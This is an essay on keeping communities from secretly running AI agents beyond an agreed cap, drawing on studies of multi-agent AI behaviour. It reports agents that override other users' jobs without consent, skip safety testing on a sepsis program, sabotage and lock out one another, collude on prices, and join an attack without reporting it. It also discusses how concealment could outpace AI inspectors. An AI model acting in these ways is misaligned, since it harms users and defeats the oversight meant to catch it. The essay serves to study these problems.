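A mitochondrion gains nothing by ruining its cell, because it cannot leave. Communities would be in a similar position if each needed goods that only the others could supply. Suppose a community's hidden AI agents add 30 to its income, but exposure would end trade worth 50. Cheating then pays only if the risk of exposure is below 60%. If the trade is worth just 10, cheating pays even if exposure is certain. Cheating may weaken this safeguard, because the hidden agents could produce what the community used to import and so reduce the value of its trade.

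Depending on the same resource does not give people a shared fate, because each can still gain at the others' expense. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this situation among AI agents in 77 scenarios, comparing a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each agent served a different user.

In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A coordinator using Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, achieved 64% of the best possible value. Teams of the same model achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they could not.

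Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16 for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario, so a settlement that judged itself by total output could overlook an attack on one of its members.

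Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved every team. Leads told to maximize the total value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. In another setting, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, better instructions alone raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. But these agents were failing to coordinate, and clearer instructions would not stop a community that deliberately cheats by hiding its agents.

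### Who pays for the policing?

Suppose the hidden agents would cost each of the other nine communities 10, and stopping them costs 30. No community would gain by acting alone, because it would pay 30 to save 10. If all nine split the cost equally, each pays about 3.3 to save 10. They can agree to this in advance, much as Swiss citizens pay for their police through taxes, although each would still prefer the others to pay. Agreeing early matters because the cost of stopping the cheater rises as its agents multiply.

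Even when everyone wants the rules kept, each may leave the checking to others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model and shared the same goals. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

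With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. For the two least capable models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points. This pattern did not hold in a second task, which was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points.

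Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it could harm patients, or try to fix the problem. Across all five models, teams scored an average of 24 points lower on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. The behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety standard with a named safety lead with authority to change any part of the program. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently.

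For the copying cap, this suggests making particular communities responsible for inspections instead of expecting all ten to keep watch. But the inspectors should not have the safety lead's sweeping authority, because an inspector that could alter anything inside another community would be well placed to take it over.

### Do AI agents enforce rules on one another?

Communities would probably use AI agents as inspectors, and some might let agents help write the rules. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents voted on with rules found by an outside search program. In one of its three settings, six agents each received ten tokens per round and could put some into a shared pool. The game increased the pool by half and divided it equally among the agents. Each contributed token returned only a quarter of a token to its contributor, so an agent earned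 more by keeping its tokens.

The search program found a rule that required agents to contribute everything and to pay a token to punish anyone who did not. This rule scored 0.472 on a measure combining output, survival and harm, compared with 0.376 for the rules that agents chose. In 30 runs of deliberation across the three settings, no agent proposed that members pay to punish others, although only ten of those runs used the setting in which agents could do so. The agents' own rules did include a 5% penalty for low contributions, but they did not require anyone to pay for enforcing it.

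The researchers then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter, which made every contribution wasteful. The search program's rule still forced agents to contribute and now scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for the agents' rules. Policing can therefore sustain a harmful rule as easily as a useful one. A cap on AI agents would need to come with a way to revise it if circumstances changed.

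An earlier experiment found large differences between models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose in each of 15 rounds between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. A punishment cost one token and took three from its target. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B nearly always chose the group with sanctions and contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens, about as much as people in a similar experiment. Unlike those people, who punished more often than they rewarded, these agents almost always rewarded. Agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, contributed only 5.4 tokens.

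Punishment can also hit the wrong targets. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish slightly lowered contributions, and agents that contributed more received more punishment, though a program converted the agents' written decisions into numbers and may have introduced errors. In *Outraged AI* (2025), language models watched unfair divisions of money between two other players and could pay to punish them. The models gave more weight to emotion than to cost. Inspectors like these might be willing to enforce rules at their own expense, but they might also be easy for an opponent to provoke.

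Without agreed rules, agents that try to enforce cooperation can end up fighting one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model, initially unaware of one another, each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work. Each model went through 120 runs of up to four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or reached no settlement.

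The truces are encouraging, but many depended on the agents recognizing that their instructions conflicted and asking a human to intervene. Communities that truly want incompatible things would have nobody above them to ask. If one community discovered another's hidden agents, it might respond by exceeding the cap too.

### Exclusion from trade

Legumes can punish unproductive bacteria because they control the bacteria's food. Nine of ten communities could likewise stop trading with the tenth once they discovered its hidden agents. This would work only if the tenth still needed them. An embargo also rewards those who break it, because a community that keeps trading in secret can take over the business the others gave up.

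*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several arrangements that might support cooperation. Six language models from 2024 and 2025, each instructed to maximize its own points, played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In the table, 0% means everyone behaved selfishly and 100% means everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the gain from full cooperation | After simulated selection |
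|---|---|---|---|
| None | One game with no history | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | New partners each round, with records of their past behaviour | 23–32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | The same partners meet again | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% | Almost 100% |

Of these safeguards, reputation most resembles trade among many communities, and it was the least effective. More detailed records made it worse. But the game assigned partners at random, and players could not refuse them as a trader could, so the result may understate how effective partner choice can be.

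Contracts were the most effective, but the game carried out the payments automatically. A settlement would need someone able to collect payments from a community with millions of hidden agents. The researchers also prove that repetition, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, but that universal selfishness remains stable too. Creating these institutions therefore does not guarantee that communities will use them to cooperate.

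Traders can also cooperate against outsiders. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale prices. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one matched prices through a public list. Powerful communities could similarly use an embargo to weaken a competitor that had obeyed every rule.

### Equal chances under the rules

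Fair meiosis works because a chromosome cannot influence the draw and has no other way into an egg or sperm. Some rules for communities could likewise keep them from influencing a draw. If a shared computing system gives every agent's request the same chance, the community with 9.8 million agents gets about 52% of the places, compared with 10% if every community has the same chance. Giving communities equal chances also leaves them no reason to send more requests than they need. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that had no other way to coordinate flooded a shared queue, which accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

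Lotteries can also choose inspectors. Suppose two of the other nine communities are secret allies of the cheater. If a lottery picks two inspectors from the nine, the chance that both are allies is 1 in 36.

However, the second condition would not hold, because hidden agents can do research or design weapons inside their own community without winning any lottery. Equal chances would therefore remove some of the benefits of cheating, but not the ones that most threaten the other communities.

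It also matters who writes the rules. In several of the Mythos 5 runs about rewriting a program, the agents agreed to a performance contest between their languages. In one, an agent proposed a contest it expected its own language to win, and in its reasoning it warned itself not to appear to be choosing measures that suited it. The other agents accepted defeat. A cap on the number of agents might look just as neutral but favour the communities with the most capable agents. One remedy, suggested by the veil of ignorance, is to agree on the rules before anyone knows whom they will favour.

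### What short experiments leave out

In most of these experiments the agents leave no descendants, so the results show how particular models behave but provide little evidence about which kinds of agents would spread if communities kept copying the most successful ones.

The simulated selection in *CoopEval* comes closest to answering this. Models with higher scores became more common over 1,000 steps, and cooperation increased under every arrangement tested except the game without safeguards. But the simulation only changed the proportions of the six original models, so no new cheater could arise to exploit the cooperative population. In the slime-mould experiment, by contrast, new cheaters evolved from a single cooperative strain.

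Short experiments, like safety tests of a single system, can miss rare events. A way of cheating that no agent discovers in 120 runs might soon appear over billions of interactions, and other agents could then copy it.

### Layers that share a flaw

Chip sales records, electricity-use data, on-site inspections and insider reports could each reveal the hidden agents. If each method has a 30% chance of missing them and the failures are independent, all four will miss them only 0.8% of the time.

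Now suppose that copies of a single AI model analyse all four kinds of evidence, with a 10% chance that the model cannot detect this kind of deception. The chance that all four analyses miss the hidden agents rises to about 11%.

Copies of one model tend to act alike. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 gave their branch of the project the same name. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, all the agents stopped cooperating at the same moment. Copies may also fail to report one another. According to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a swarm of agents carried out a real attack, and there is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it.

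Small differences between copies can sometimes help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine similar agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out their requests well. Giving each agent a different private number raised the average number of jobs completed from 6.0 to 7.25 for one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 for another. Giving all nine the same number did not produce this improvement, and a third model made the same choice whatever number it was given.

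Giving each inspector a private number can stop them from all checking the same place, but inspectors that share a model will still miss whatever that model can't recognize. To catch what one model misses, communities would need inspectors built on different models, preferably from different developers. Similarity is also a weakness for the cheater, because if its hidden agents are all alike, a method that exposes one may expose the rest.

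### When cheaters adapt faster than their police

Tasmanian devils fell behind their contagious tumours partly because they reproduce slowly. AI cheaters could outpace human inspectors by a much wider margin. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that AI systems could pass on what they learn and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare these kinds of adaptation mathematically. Individuals in their model choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. A lineage grows fastest if the fraction *f* that chooses the first action equals *p*, the probability that this action succeeds. Otherwise, the expected loss in the logarithm of its growth each generation is

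*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

If conditions change so that *p* is 0.8 while *f* is still 0.5, the lineage's growth factor per generation is typically about 18% smaller than it could have been. Once *f* reaches 0.7, the loss is about 2.5%.

Lineages can close this gap in three ways:

- **Natural selection:** Individuals that already behave well become more common, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first.
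- **Inherited learning:** Individuals improve their behaviour and pass the improvement on.
- **Self-directed search:** Individuals also create several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

If learning is effective enough, adaptation is fastest through self-directed search and slowest through natural selection. Testing more variants always speeds up adaptation, though with diminishing returns.

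Inspectors could use AI to search for better methods too, but they would get worse feedback. The cheating community can see whether an inspection missed its agents, but the inspectors can't. Lo and Zhao show that if a system judges its variants by the wrong standard, more search only makes it settle on the wrong behaviour faster. Inspectors that trained only on violations they had already caught could become very good at finding those kinds while missing new ones. One solution would be for other communities to test them regularly by planting violations.

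Much depends on how quickly inspectors can counter new methods of concealment compared with how quickly the cheater finds them. If the cheater finds a new method every 30 days and inspectors need 10 days to counter it, concealment works a third of the time. If the cheater needs 10 days and inspectors need 30, the cheater always has a method that works.

Slowing the cheater's growth would therefore give slow inspectors more time. At 10% a month, the hidden population would take just under two years to grow from one million to nine million and match the other nine communities combined. If limits on new chips held its growth to 2% a month, it would take more than nine years.
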